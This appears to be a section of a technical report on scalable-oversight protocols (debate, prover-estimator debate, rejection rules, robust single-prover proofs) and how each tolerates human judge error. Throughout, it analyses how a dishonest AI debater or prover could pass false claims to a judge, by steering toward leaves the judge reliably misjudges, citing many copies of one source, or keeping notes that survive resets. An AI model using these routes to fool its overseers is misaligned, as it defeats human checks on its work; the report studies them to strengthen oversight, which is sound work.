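The 2025 preprint contains one explicit model of human error, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it to show that stable arguments exist for questions with enough independent evidence.

They start with a true oracle O\* and a distribution 𝒫 over possible human judges O. A judge drawn from 𝒫 is a noisy approximation of O\*, either because people make mistakes or because the answer is genuinely uncertain. A problem is *s-supported* (Definition 8.1 of the preprint) if, for every judgement uᵢ needed to check a proof, there are s other questions vᵢ¹, …, vᵢˢ that each reveal the answer to uᵢ almost every time:

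P[O(vᵢʲ) = O\*(uᵢ), given the answers to the other pieces of evidence] ≥ 1 − ε/(4n).

In the pull-request debate, uᵢ could be the question of which library version runs in production. The evidence might include the server's startup log, the file that lists installed packages, and a test whose output differs between versions. The judge assesses each piece, and the majority of these assessments decides the answer.

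With ε = 0.1 and n = 512,000, each piece may mislead the judge only about once in 20 million times. The limit on β is on the same scale, because both must be small compared with a margin of 1/n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the figure for convenience, and note that a constant accuracy such as 2/3 would also work if the number of pieces grew in proportion to log(n/ε). By a standard bound on majority votes, about 290 pieces would reach the required accuracy if each were right two thirds of the time, whatever the others show.

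Theorem 8.3 of the preprint turns an s-supported problem into one with a stable decomposition. The proof replaces every original judgement with a majority vote and repeats the voting at each level of the argument, with fresh evidence for every copy. If each vote uses κ copies and there are d levels, one judgement needs κ^d pieces of evidence. For ε = 0.1, depth 2 and a full argument of n² steps, the proof's formula gives a κ of roughly 100, so each judgement needs about 10,000 independent pieces of evidence, which is more than most questions about software or science have.

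The technique is much older than debate. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), von Neumann studied machines built from parts that sometimes fail, and treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration". *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes his basic component, a gate that takes three yes-or-no inputs and returns the majority answer. If each input is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 2.8 percent when p is 10 percent.

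In von Neumann's model, the gate itself can also fail. If it fails 1 percent of the time, three rounds of voting reduce a 10 percent error rate to 3.7, then 1.4, then 1.1 percent. The method works only if the gates' error rate is below a threshold, which is one in six for repeated three-way votes. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) identifies alternating between computing and error-correcting stages as the hallmark of the construction. Theorem 8.3 uses a simpler form of this alternation, because a program can count the votes without error and only the evidence can mislead.

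### When the evidence fails together

*On reliable computation by noisy random Boolean formulas* (2012) notes that the original analysis treats each gate's errors as independent to keep the mathematics simple. That may be reasonable for separate electronic parts, but pieces of evidence often share a source, and people who judge them often share a misconception.

Suppose each piece of evidence about the library version is wrong 10 percent of the time. The table compares votes among such pieces when their errors are related in different ways. In the second row, a shared source makes all the pieces wrong together 5 percent of the time, and the remaining errors are independent. In the last row, the errors coincide in whatever way makes the vote wrong most often.

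| How the errors arise | One piece wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 2.8% | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Half from a shared source | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All from a shared source | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| In the most damaging combination | 10% | 15% | 19.8% |

Adding evidence reduces only the independent part of the error. In the second row, going from three pieces of evidence to 101 lowers the error by less than one percentage point. In the last row, voting increases the error, because the errors always occur in groups just large enough to win the vote.

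Definition 8.1 excludes these cases because it requires each piece to remain reliable even when the others are wrong. In the second row, when two of the three pieces are wrong, the third is also wrong about 95 percent of the time, but the definition allows this only once in 20 million times.

A stricter voting rule can't correct an error that affects every vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) links the choice of voting threshold to how errors correlate. But when the shared source in the example is wrong, all 101 pieces agree on the wrong version, so even a unanimity rule accepts it.

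*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same difficulty in safety research. A reviewer might have to judge how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. According to the paper, experts will probably disagree about some such judgements even after a protocol has broken the task into parts. In another of its examples, an overall safety assessment rests on four research outputs with correlated uncertainty, and a reviewer who assessed each output well could still have trouble combining them.

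Correlation also limits how much voting can improve stability. The preprint's definition used conditional probabilities, which prevented B from supposing that many pieces of evidence would fail together, but the corrected definition allows this. Suppose ten sub-claims must all hold, and each is backed by 101 pieces of evidence. B can say that one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and that 51 of its 101 pieces are misleading. Each piece then has only about a 5 percent chance of being misleading, yet the conclusion is certainly false. This makes ρ about 20, compared with 10 for the same argument without voting. Under the corrected definition, voting on each step does not make a conjunctive argument stable, however much evidence there is.

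### Why independence matters for safety

Since soundness doesn't require stability, an unstable argument can prevent the developer from getting a true answer but doesn't help a false claim. Majority voting introduces a new risk because it changes the question from whether the pull request is correct to whether it is correct according to majority votes over the evidence. Soundness then applies to the new question. Theorem 8.3 shows that the two questions have the same answer if the problem is s-supported, but otherwise their answers can differ.

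Suppose the production system runs version 3 of the library, which breaks the new code. The prover offers 101 documents as evidence that the system runs version 2, all copied from the same outdated manual. The judge finds each one convincing, so the vote goes to version 2. That makes the prover's claim that the pull request is correct the right answer to the question under debate. An honest estimator has no false answer to expose, even if it can identify the installed version. The developer accepts faulty code even though the protocol works as the theorem describes.

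Asking the judge more questions of the same kind doesn't reveal the flaw, because the judge's 101 answers would look the same if the documents were independent and correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that no one can verify s-supportedness by consulting the oracles, and that verifying it takes causal or other knowledge about the problem. Here, someone has to find out where the documents came from to tell the two cases apart.

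It also isn't enough for independent evidence to exist in principle. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving pointed out that mathematicians can rewrite a problem algebraically so that every answer has plenty of independent support. The new questions would be useless in a debate if the prover couldn't answer them, which is why the theorem also requires 𝒜-provability. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, gave a less artificial example, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proves one theorem by using another. Only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

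Someone therefore has to judge whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assign this to the human judge, perhaps with the help of a further debate, but leave open how to do it in general. Mistakes about independence are more dangerous than mistakes about a single document. A judge who misreads one of 101 independent documents can still reach the right answer from the other 100, but a judge who mistakes 101 copies of one document for independent evidence has no other documents to correct the error.

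## Can honesty be guaranteed on every question without a better judge?

Prover-estimator debate limits a liar's gains only on average, so a prover may still profit from lying about particular questions. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that closes this gap for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each top-level question separately. The proof still takes the judge's answer at the leaf as the truth. A liar may also reach a losing leaf so rarely that a little noise in the judge's answers hides those losses.

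### How many lies does a false conclusion need?

Suppose a research agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on the subject support it, and debater A says that 66 of the 99 papers do. If most of the papers actually don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of A's 66 claims are false. If debater B picks one of the 66 at random, the chance of finding a false claim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26 percent. If A had claimed only 50 supporters, a single false claim could have decided the outcome, and B's chance of finding it would be 2 percent.

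*Fractional block sensitivity* measures this for any rule that combines answers. It is 1 divided by the chance that the best random check finds a lie when the liar has placed the lies where they are hardest to find. In Li and colleagues' two main examples, a majority vote with two thirds in favor has a sensitivity of 4, and a claim that needs all of its q parts to hold has a sensitivity of q.

| Rule and A's stated answers | Fewest lies behind a false conclusion | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
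|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 in favor | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favor | 17 | 3.9 (4 for a very large number of papers) | 26% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favor | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 must hold | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The formal definition uses *sensitive blocks*. A set S of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing A's answers to all of them reverses the conclusion. The sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which maximizes a sum under limits that are also sums:

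maximize Σ_S w_S, with every w_S ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, Σ_{S containing i} w_S ≤ 1.

The program gives each sensitive block a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim can total at most 1. Multiplying the weight of a block S by a small ε gives the probability that exactly the answers in S are wrong. Each sub-claim is then wrong with probability at most ε, while the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the sensitivity. In the corrected version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that bounding this sensitivity is equivalent to the ρ-stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

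Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same solution value. Here it puts weights on sub-claims instead of blocks:

minimize Σ_i t_i, with every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block S, Σ_{i in S} t_i ≥ 1.

The dual describes how B should divide its attention so that every set of lies that could change the conclusion receives at least one unit and the total is as small as possible. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the dual as hitting them.

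An example with three papers illustrates both programs. If A says that all three support the claim, any two of them form a sensitive block. Giving each of the three pairs a weight of 1/2 satisfies the limits, and the weights add up to 1.5. In the dual, giving each paper a weight of 1/2 gives every pair a total of 1, and the three weights again add up to 1.5. A false conclusion needs two lies, so a random check finds a lie with probability 2/3, which is 1/1.5. The measure is called "fractional" because it allows weights like 1/2. With whole weights, only one pair would fit, and the result would be the older measure called block sensitivity, as *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes.

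### The protocol and its proof

Before the debate, all parties agree on a rule for combining answers, a number of splits d and a sensitivity limit ρ.

1. A answers the top-level question x.
2. A splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers every one of them. If the rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give A's answer for the current claim, A loses.
3. B solves the dual program for A's stated answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, A loses.
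4. B picks one sub-claim at random, choosing sub-claim i with probability t_i / Σ_j t_j. The debate continues with A's answer to it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until there have been d splits.
5. The judge answers the leaf question. A wins if the judge agrees with A's answer, and loses otherwise.

An honest A who can answer every question in a sufficiently stable tree passes each check and wins every run. Now suppose a dishonest A has answered the current claim falsely and passed the checks. At least one of A's answers to the sub-claims must also be false, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Let S be the set of all the false answers to the sub-claims. Reversing the answers in S would make every sub-claim's answer correct and so reverse the conclusion, which makes S a sensitive block.

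The dual gives S a weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so B picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies at each later split. With probability at least ρ^−d, then, after d splits A has either already lost or is defending a false answer at a leaf, which the judge rejects.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a liar loses at least one run in 1,024 on average. The judge answers one leaf question per run, and about 4,700 runs are enough to catch the liar with 99 percent probability. If every split has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves.

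Here B only needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to know which sub-claims matter to the conclusion. It never has to find out which sub-claim is false. B did have to do this in the 2018 protocol, which made that protocol vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

### What changes for the debaters?

The earlier example of the composite number, with three splits into ten intervals each, shows the difference. In prover-estimator debate, A chose the interval and could profit if the factor lay elsewhere. Now B chooses at random, so A loses one run in 1,000 for every such number, wherever the factor is. The guarantee still contains an average, but it is taken over B's random choices in debates about one question.

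B's strategy also no longer depends on A's, because B needs only the answers A has written down. The same random choice works against every A, even one with unlimited computing power, so honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters rather than one side of a Stackelberg equilibrium. B must solve the dual program, which can have up to 2^q constraints, but for a majority vote the solution is equal weights on the sub-claims that A says support the conclusion.

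Honesty is therefore the best strategy on each question, but by a small margin. A liar who loses only one run in 1,024 collects the winner's reward in the other 1,023. With the same ρ and d, prover-estimator debate has a margin of 1/4,096, a quarter as large. The new protocol also rejects the same honest arguments as prover-estimator debate. For example, if exactly 50 of 99 papers support a true claim and the limit is 4, A can't defend the claim with that vote.

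Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better as long as it treats human judgement as a black box. They combine an honest B and the judge into a single checker, which sees the whole tree and may ask the oracle m questions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf questions are different. There are many sets of leaf answers for which changing the whole set would reverse the top-level answer, and m questions cannot cover them all. For at least one of these sets, the checker asks about any answer in it with probability at most m/ρ^d. Changing exactly those answers would change the right verdict, but it would change the checker's behaviour with at most that probability.

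A checker that is right 99 percent of the time in both cases needs at least 0.98 · ρ^d questions, or 1,004 in the example. The protocol uses 4,700, less than five times that minimum.

The bound applies to the total number of questions that B and the judge ask the oracle, so it is compatible with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result that a judge has to read very little when the debaters have unlimited power. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one question to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion leaves.

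To get below ρ^d, a protocol has to use something about human judgement beyond its answers. Classical proof systems use the code of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of a human judge. In one of their single-prover proofs, Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle has a simple algebraic form, so the bound doesn't apply to that proof either.

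### The last line of the proof

The proof ends when A defends a false answer at a leaf and the oracle disagrees, as it must, because Li and colleagues define the right answer to a leaf question as the oracle's answer. If a human judge who can be wrong replaces the oracle, A loses only if the judge gets that leaf right. This report adds such a judge to the proof in its own calculations below.

Suppose A lies in the tree with five splits and 99 papers at each, and hides 17 lies under every false claim. The lies reach 17^5 leaves, about 1.4 million out of 9.5 billion. If the judge always gets those leaves wrong and the rest right, it is right on more than 99.98 percent of the leaves, but A never loses, however many times the debate runs. If all the sub-claims had to hold instead, A would need only one misjudged leaf.

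An honest A is vulnerable as well. If the tree contains one leaf that the judge always gets wrong, a dishonest B can lead every run to it, because B doesn't have to choose sub-claims at random. The protocol could prevent this by choosing the sub-claim at random itself. Only about one run in a billion would then reach any particular leaf, so a few persistent errors would barely reduce an honest A's chance of winning. But a random choice doesn't stop a dishonest A, who writes the sub-claims, from looking for a split whose false leaves the judge will accept.

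The agreed rule for checking splits must also reject every split in which correct answers to the sub-claims could lead to a false conclusion, and Li and colleagues require that humans can easily verify this. The rule may reject some valid splits, since an honest A can offer others. But if it accepts an invalid split, A could get a false claim past the judge by dividing it into sub-claims that are all true, leaving no false leaf for B to find.

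### How much noise can the protocol bear?

Fresh noise is a problem here because the event that exposes a liar is so rare. Let p be the probability that the judge gets a leaf question wrong, independently each time. An honest A then loses a run with probability p. A liar who reaches a false leaf with the minimum probability, ρ^−d, loses with probability

p + (1 − 2p) · ρ^−d.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the two debaters' loss rates differ by less than 1 in 1,000 runs. The developer has to count losses rather than reject A after a single one, because even if the judge errs on only one in 10,240 leaves, an honest A would have about a 37 percent chance of losing at least once in 4,700 runs.

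| Judge's error rate at a leaf | Honest A's losses per 100,000 runs | Liar's losses per 100,000 runs | Runs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,240 | 10 | 107 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 98 | 195 | 32,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,096 | 245,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,078 | 3.2 million |

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) relates the number of samples needed to tell two known distributions apart to the Hellinger divergence, a measure of the distance between them. For these loss rates, this implies that the number of runs grows like ρ^d when there is no noise, but like p · ρ^(2d) when noise is much more common than exposure. A sixth split would multiply the runs by 4 in the first row of the table and by about 16 in the last.

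The last two rows also assume that the developer knows p almost exactly. An honest A would look like a liar if its leaf questions were slightly harder, so that the judge erred 1.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Usually a developer can at best establish an upper limit on p. That limit has to be well below 1 in 1,024, because an honest debater whose judge errs that often loses as often as a liar whose judge never errs.

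Asking the judge the same leaf question several times requires far fewer answers than running more debates. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) studies algorithms that receive each answer with independent noise and may repeat their questions. Such an algorithm can reliably recover n answers by asking for each one a number of times proportional to log n. In the debate, if a judge errs 10 percent of the time, the majority of 13 answers is wrong on only about one leaf in 10,000. Eleven thousand runs with 13 answers each take about 140,000 answers, compared with 3.2 million when the developer runs more debates instead. If the developer asks again only when the first answer goes against A, about 17,000 answers are enough.

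B could reduce the burden further by doing the search itself. It could debate copies of A several thousand times, predict the judge's answer in each debate, and bring the judge only a leaf where B expects A to lose. With an error rate of 1 percent, an honest A would then lose only 1 percent of debates. However, B would again be free to choose the leaf, so a dishonest B could reach a persistent error every time.

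### Asking again does not correct a misconception

All these remedies depend on the noise being drawn anew each time a question is asked. Gu and colleagues distinguish their model from one without resampling, in which repeating a question gives the same answer.

Human errors are usually a mixture of fresh and persistent ones. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, asked 113 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and gave them the same 80 pairs three times. Averaging a person's own three answers improved the results, but averaging answers from three different people improved them more. A second experiment spread the repetitions over three weeks, which brought no further benefit.

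Carragher and Hancock also describe an earlier study in which people judged 200 pairs of faces on three consecutive days. They were right about 90 percent of the time each day, and right on all three days for 75 to 80 percent of the pairs. That second figure would have been 73 percent if errors were independent from day to day, and 90 percent if people missed the same pairs every day, so most of the errors were independent. But if a person always gets some pairs wrong and errs at random on the rest, the figures imply persistent errors on roughly 1 to 5 percent of pairs. Matching faces differs from checking a leaf question, but an error rate in that range would be more than ten times the 1 in 1,024 that the debate can tolerate.

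Choosing more skilled judges may reduce the total error but make it less useful to ask the same judge repeatedly. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging one person's repeated estimates helped at first. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same estimate each time, so averaging their own estimates no longer helped. Averaging across people still helped, which suggests that a second opinion on an expert judge's answer should come from another judge.

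Li and colleagues thus replaced an average over top-level questions with a guarantee for each one, without relaxing the requirements on the judge, and in one respect the requirements are stricter. An average guarantee can still hold when there are a few top-level questions whose leaves the judge reliably gets wrong, if those questions are rare enough, but a guarantee for a particular question x requires the judge's persistent errors to make up less than ρ^−d of the leaves that B's random choices reach in the tree A builds for x. If a misconception lets A defend a false answer about one pull request in a thousand, the protocol guarantees nothing for that pull request, however well the judge does on the other 999.

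## Which protocols allow a bounded share of wrong answers in unknown places?

The guarantees so far fail if a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards leaf questions that the judge reliably gets wrong. Two approaches can tolerate such a judge if its wrong answers are few, even if nobody knows where they are. In a 2025 proposal from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one debater may overrule the judge on a small share of questions. In single-prover proofs from 2026, the computation gives the same output even if a small share of the answers changes. The two approaches measure that share against different totals, which largely determines which true claims they can still prove.

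### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts with a procedure that would be safe if the judge made only random errors. To protect it against systematic ones, he assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Debater A argues that a claim is true, and debater B tries to refute it. B also gets a new power, with two rules:

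- **Rewrite:** B chooses a classifier, which labels every possible question "accept" or "reject". If the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, B may replace the judge's answer with any other.
- **Infrequent:** the rejected questions may have a total weight of at most ε under μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives errors on any share ε of the questions. Irving states this without proof, but the reasoning is short. If A's claim is false, B can work out which questions the judge gets wrong, reject only those answers, and replace them with the correct ones. The debate then goes as it would before a perfect judge, and B wins.

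If A's claim is true, a dishonest B can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones. The judge's own errors add to these, so A can be sure of winning only if its argument still holds when wrong answers have a total weight of up to 2ε.

### One decisive question, or 401 separate ones

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 100,000 questions and ε is 0.1 percent, so B may reject up to 100 of them. In the pull-request debate, A's claim depends only on the question of which version of the library runs in production. The judge answers it correctly, but B rejects the question, writes in a different version and wins, so A cannot prove a true claim.

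Suppose A claims that the new code works on most of the company's 401 servers, and μ contains one question about each server. The code works on all of them. The judge is wrong about 100 of the servers, and B rewrites the answers for another 100. The remaining 201 answers are a majority, so A wins. With 400 servers, the vote could have ended in a tie.

The number of servers A needs grows with the number of questions in μ. If μ covers a billion questions instead of 100,000, B may reject a million of them, and A needs more than four million separate facts about one pull request.

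### The halting-problem objection

Wei Dai raised this difficulty in the comments on Irving's post, using the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can solve it in every case. Dai replaced the human judge with an oracle that always answers correctly, and let μ be uniform over all programs.

Suppose A wants to establish whether a program T halts. Unless A can prove the answer without help, the argument has to rely on the oracle's answers about T and related programs. These programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so B can reject the oracle's answers about all of them, and A can hardly use the oracle even though it never makes a mistake. Among programs of 1,000 bits, an ε of 0.1 percent lets B reject about 10^298 answers, far more than any argument could mention.

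Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies to human judges. Irving answered another question in the same comment, about how to choose ε, but did not discuss the analogy.

The objection seems right whenever μ spreads its weight over far more questions than one argument can use. B can't reject a question that carries more than ε of the weight by itself, so A could rely on questions that people ask very often. But leaf questions tend to be specific, such as which version one server ran on one date, and each has almost no weight among all the questions people ask. Restricting μ to questions about the pull request would help A, because the judge would then have to be right on all but a share ε of a much narrower set.

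### A frozen copy of the challenger

B's classifier has to label every possible question. For questions of 1,000 bits, the list of labels would have 2^1000 entries, so B cannot write it down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of B as the classifier:

1. The debate starts with the top-level question x.
2. The developer saves B's internal state at that point. Irving calls the saved copy Cliff.
3. The developer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff about each one, to check that it doesn't reject too many.
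4. A and B debate as usual. If Cliff rejects a question that comes up for the judge, B may set the answer.

As in cross-examination, the developer resets Cliff after every question. Step 3 needs no human answers, because it only counts rejections. With about 32,000 draws, the developer can tell with 99 percent confidence whether Cliff rejects 0.1 percent or 0.2 percent of questions. But the developer has to know μ well enough to draw from it.

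B sees x before the developer saves Cliff, so B can aim its rejections at x, as Dai's objection supposes. A presents its argument only after Cliff is saved, which helps an honest A. Suppose A has two separate arguments for a true claim, each depending on one decisive question, and rejecting either question would use slightly more than half of B's allowance. B can reject only one of the questions, so A uses the other argument. If B could choose its rejections after hearing A's argument, it could defeat whichever one A used.

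Irving does not prove that this version works for debaters with limited computing power. Right after hearing x, Cliff would have to foresee every question worth rejecting anywhere in the tree, whereas a dishonest A needs only one judge error that Cliff has missed. A limited B can also reject only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. It can describe "every question that depends on whether the documentation is current" this way, but it may not be able to do the same for questions affected by a thousand unrelated misconceptions.

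Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can raise the same question, so B cannot simply divide its allowance among them. He guessed, without confidence, that some meaningful guarantee would survive for limited debaters. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, includes the related open question of whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

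Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a much more detailed theory of human error, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. This is a problem for the rejection rules, which treat error as a property of the question. If flattery during a debate leads the judge to wrongly answer a question that people normally get right, an ε measured under normal conditions will be too low.

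### Why a proof has to treat the judge as a black box

Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, so their protocols use a single *prover*, which tries to convince a *verifier* that can ask the judge a few questions.

A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold whatever oracle the parties consult. Chen and colleagues adopt UK AISI's view that only such results are relevant to AI safety, since nobody can inspect how human judgement works. The best-known single-prover results do not relativize, because their proofs turn logic into arithmetic, replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as x = 5 and y = 7, where "x or y" equals −23. Two different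 formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so one check at a random point will usually expose a false claim.

This technique fails when the computation includes a human answer. If the bits of a question encode a line of code, the verifier would have to ask an engineer about a line whose first bit is 5, and no such line exists.

A better technique cannot solve the problem in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that, for some computations with t steps, any verifier who asks a random oracle far fewer than t questions will accept false claims. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the verifier only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

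For example, suppose a program asks 10,000 questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. The number is even, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this. If one answer, chosen at random, is then reversed, the number becomes odd, but a cheating prover can send the same messages the honest prover would have sent before the change. A verifier that asks 100 of the 10,000 questions has a 1 percent chance of asking the one whose answer changed, so it is almost as likely to accept the false claim as it was to accept the true one.

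This result does not apply to debate, because the second debater can point to the reversed answer. A single-prover proof must avoid the result another way, possibly by excluding computations in which a single answer can decide the outcome.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

An ε-robust computation keeps its output if at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. In the most economical protocol that Chen and colleagues give for such computations, the judge answers only a random sample of the questions:

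1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question with its answer. It sends the verifier a *hash* of the list, a short fingerprint that exposes any later change.
2. The prover shows, with a standard cryptographic protocol, that the listed answers lead to the output it claims. This step needs no human judgement, because the list already contains the answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge answers the same questions.
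4. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

If the claimed output is false, robustness implies that more than a share ε of the listed answers are wrong. The chance that the sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 13.6 percent. For ε = 1 percent, the judge answers 200 questions, whether the computation uses 10,000 or 10 billion. Three independent runs reduce this chance to about 0.25 percent.

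When later questions depend on earlier answers, one changed answer may lead to an entirely different series of questions. Chen and colleagues count only the wrong answers to questions actually asked, so robustness depends on the judge as well as on the design of the computation. A procedure may tolerate 100 wrong answers when all the others are right, but fail if a single wrong answer leads to other questions that the judge gets wrong.

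The hash protects only against provers with limited computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against provers with unlimited power. If no question depends on the answer to another, the judge still answers a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. If the questions form d successive levels, the number is roughly proportional to d/ε. Either way, the verifier's own work grows with ε times the total number of questions, so it can become large even though the judge's work does not.

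*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this extra work with the same trick as Irving's frozen copy. The prover computes its long list but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one entry, resets the prover to its saved state, and asks for the next. The prover can't adjust a lie to fit earlier questions because it has no memory of them. The judge again answers about 1/ε questions, and the guarantee holds without cryptography even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the reset doesn't erase.

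Guan and colleagues tested an implementation with the judge from the 2018 digit experiment, a neural network that sees six pixels of an image. They computed whether most of the network's answers, over many random sets of six pixels, name a particular digit. As the number of questions rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier always needed about 76 questions to keep the chance of accepting a false output near one in a trillion. If the verifier relied on random checks alone, 76 checks would correspond to an ε of about 0.3.

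The method saved the verifier work, but for the largest computations the prover took about 60 times as long as running them directly. The experiment counted the network's answers as correct by definition, so it measured how many questions the method saves but not how often the majority named the right digit.

### How many of the judge's own errors fit within ε?

A robust computation tolerates the judge's mistakes as well as the prover's lies, but both draw on the same allowance.

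Suppose a majority vote covers 10,000 questions fixed in advance, of which 7,000 should get the answer "yes". Changing 2,000 of those answers produces a tie, so the margin is 20 percent of the questions. If the judge reliably gets some of the 7,000 wrong, the margin shrinks, and the verifier has to check more answers to find a lie that could reverse the result.

| Answers the judge reliably gets wrong | Margin left for the prover's lies | Questions the judge must answer |
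|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 20 |
| 15% | 5% | 40 |
| 19% | 1% | 200 |
| 20% | None | No number is enough |

This vote still works when the judge is persistently wrong about 19 percent of the questions, whereas one misjudged leaf in a trillion could defeat the 2018 protocol. The vote tolerates this many errors because of its simple structure as a single vote. In the tree with five levels of 99 papers, 66 of them in favor at each level, lies on about 0.015 percent of the leaves can reverse the conclusion. The judge's errors and the prover's lies together would have to stay below that share, and even with a perfect judge, each check would take about 13,000 questions.

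Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input. A majority vote fails their definition if any input could produce a close result, because a close vote has hardly any margin. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input under debate, so their definition admits votes with a clear result, even though the verifier doesn't know in advance that the result is clear.

For a vote, the verifier can solve this by demanding a margin. Suppose the prover must list at least 60 percent "yes" answers to prove a majority. If there is no true majority, at least 10 percent of the list is false, and 20 random checks will probably find a false entry. This prevents the prover from exploiting a close vote, but an honest prover can't prove a true majority of 55 percent.

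### An oracle that is a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also give a proof that needs no robustness and uses only one question to the oracle. The oracle must be a polynomial of low degree (its highest powers are small) over a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements.

The prover encodes all the questions in a polynomial G and all the answers in a polynomial F. If every answer is right, F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z. The prover commits to both polynomials and shows that the answers in F lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point u, obtains F(u) and G(u), and asks the oracle for O(G(u)).

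Two different polynomials of degree at most D can agree at no more than D points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, D is a billion. In a field of 2^128 elements, a false F would therefore pass the check with a probability of at most about 3 in 10^30. Barbara and colleagues explain that their impossibility proof doesn't carry over to such oracles because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere, so nobody can reverse one answer and leave the rest unchanged.

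This result suits databases better than people. A standard method turns any table of yes-or-no answers into a low-degree polynomial whose value at a random point is a weighted sum of all the answers in the table. A company can compute that sum for a database, but computing it for a human judge would require first asking the judge every possible question.

The method also does not protect against the judge's errors. A single error in the table changes the polynomial at almost every point, and the proof then verifies the computation with that error included.

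### What each protocol gives up

Suppose a computation asks 10,000 questions about a pull request, μ gives equal weight to a billion questions including these, and ε is 0.1 percent. In the rejection protocol, B may overwrite a million answers, enough to include all 10,000. In a robust computation, ε applies only to the 10,000 questions, so the output only has to tolerate ten wrong answers. This weaker requirement makes many more true claims provable and avoids Dai's objection.

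The smaller total also requires a more accurate judge. Suppose a misconception makes the judge wrong about all 10,000 questions. They make up only 0.001 percent of μ, so in the rejection protocol an unlimited B can correct every one of them and defeat a false claim. But the single-prover proof would confirm the false claim, because the prover's list matches the judge's answers.

| Method | ε is a share of | A true claim that depends on one answer | A false claim that depends on one answer |
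|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection protocol, unlimited debaters | All questions, weighted by μ | Fails, unless that question has more than ε of the weight | Fails |
| Proof for robust computations | The questions this computation asks | Passes | May pass, because the computation is not robust |
| Proof for low-degree oracles | There is no allowance for error | Passes | Fails if the oracle is right, but passes if its error supports the claim |

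The two approaches therefore make opposite errors when an argument isn't robust. The rejection protocol refuses the argument even if its conclusion is true, much as prover-estimator debate does with unstable arguments. In the single-prover proofs, an honest prover doesn't need robustness to convince the verifier, but without it a dishonest prover can convince the verifier of a false claim. The developer so has to exclude computations that aren't robust, along with the true claims that depend on them.

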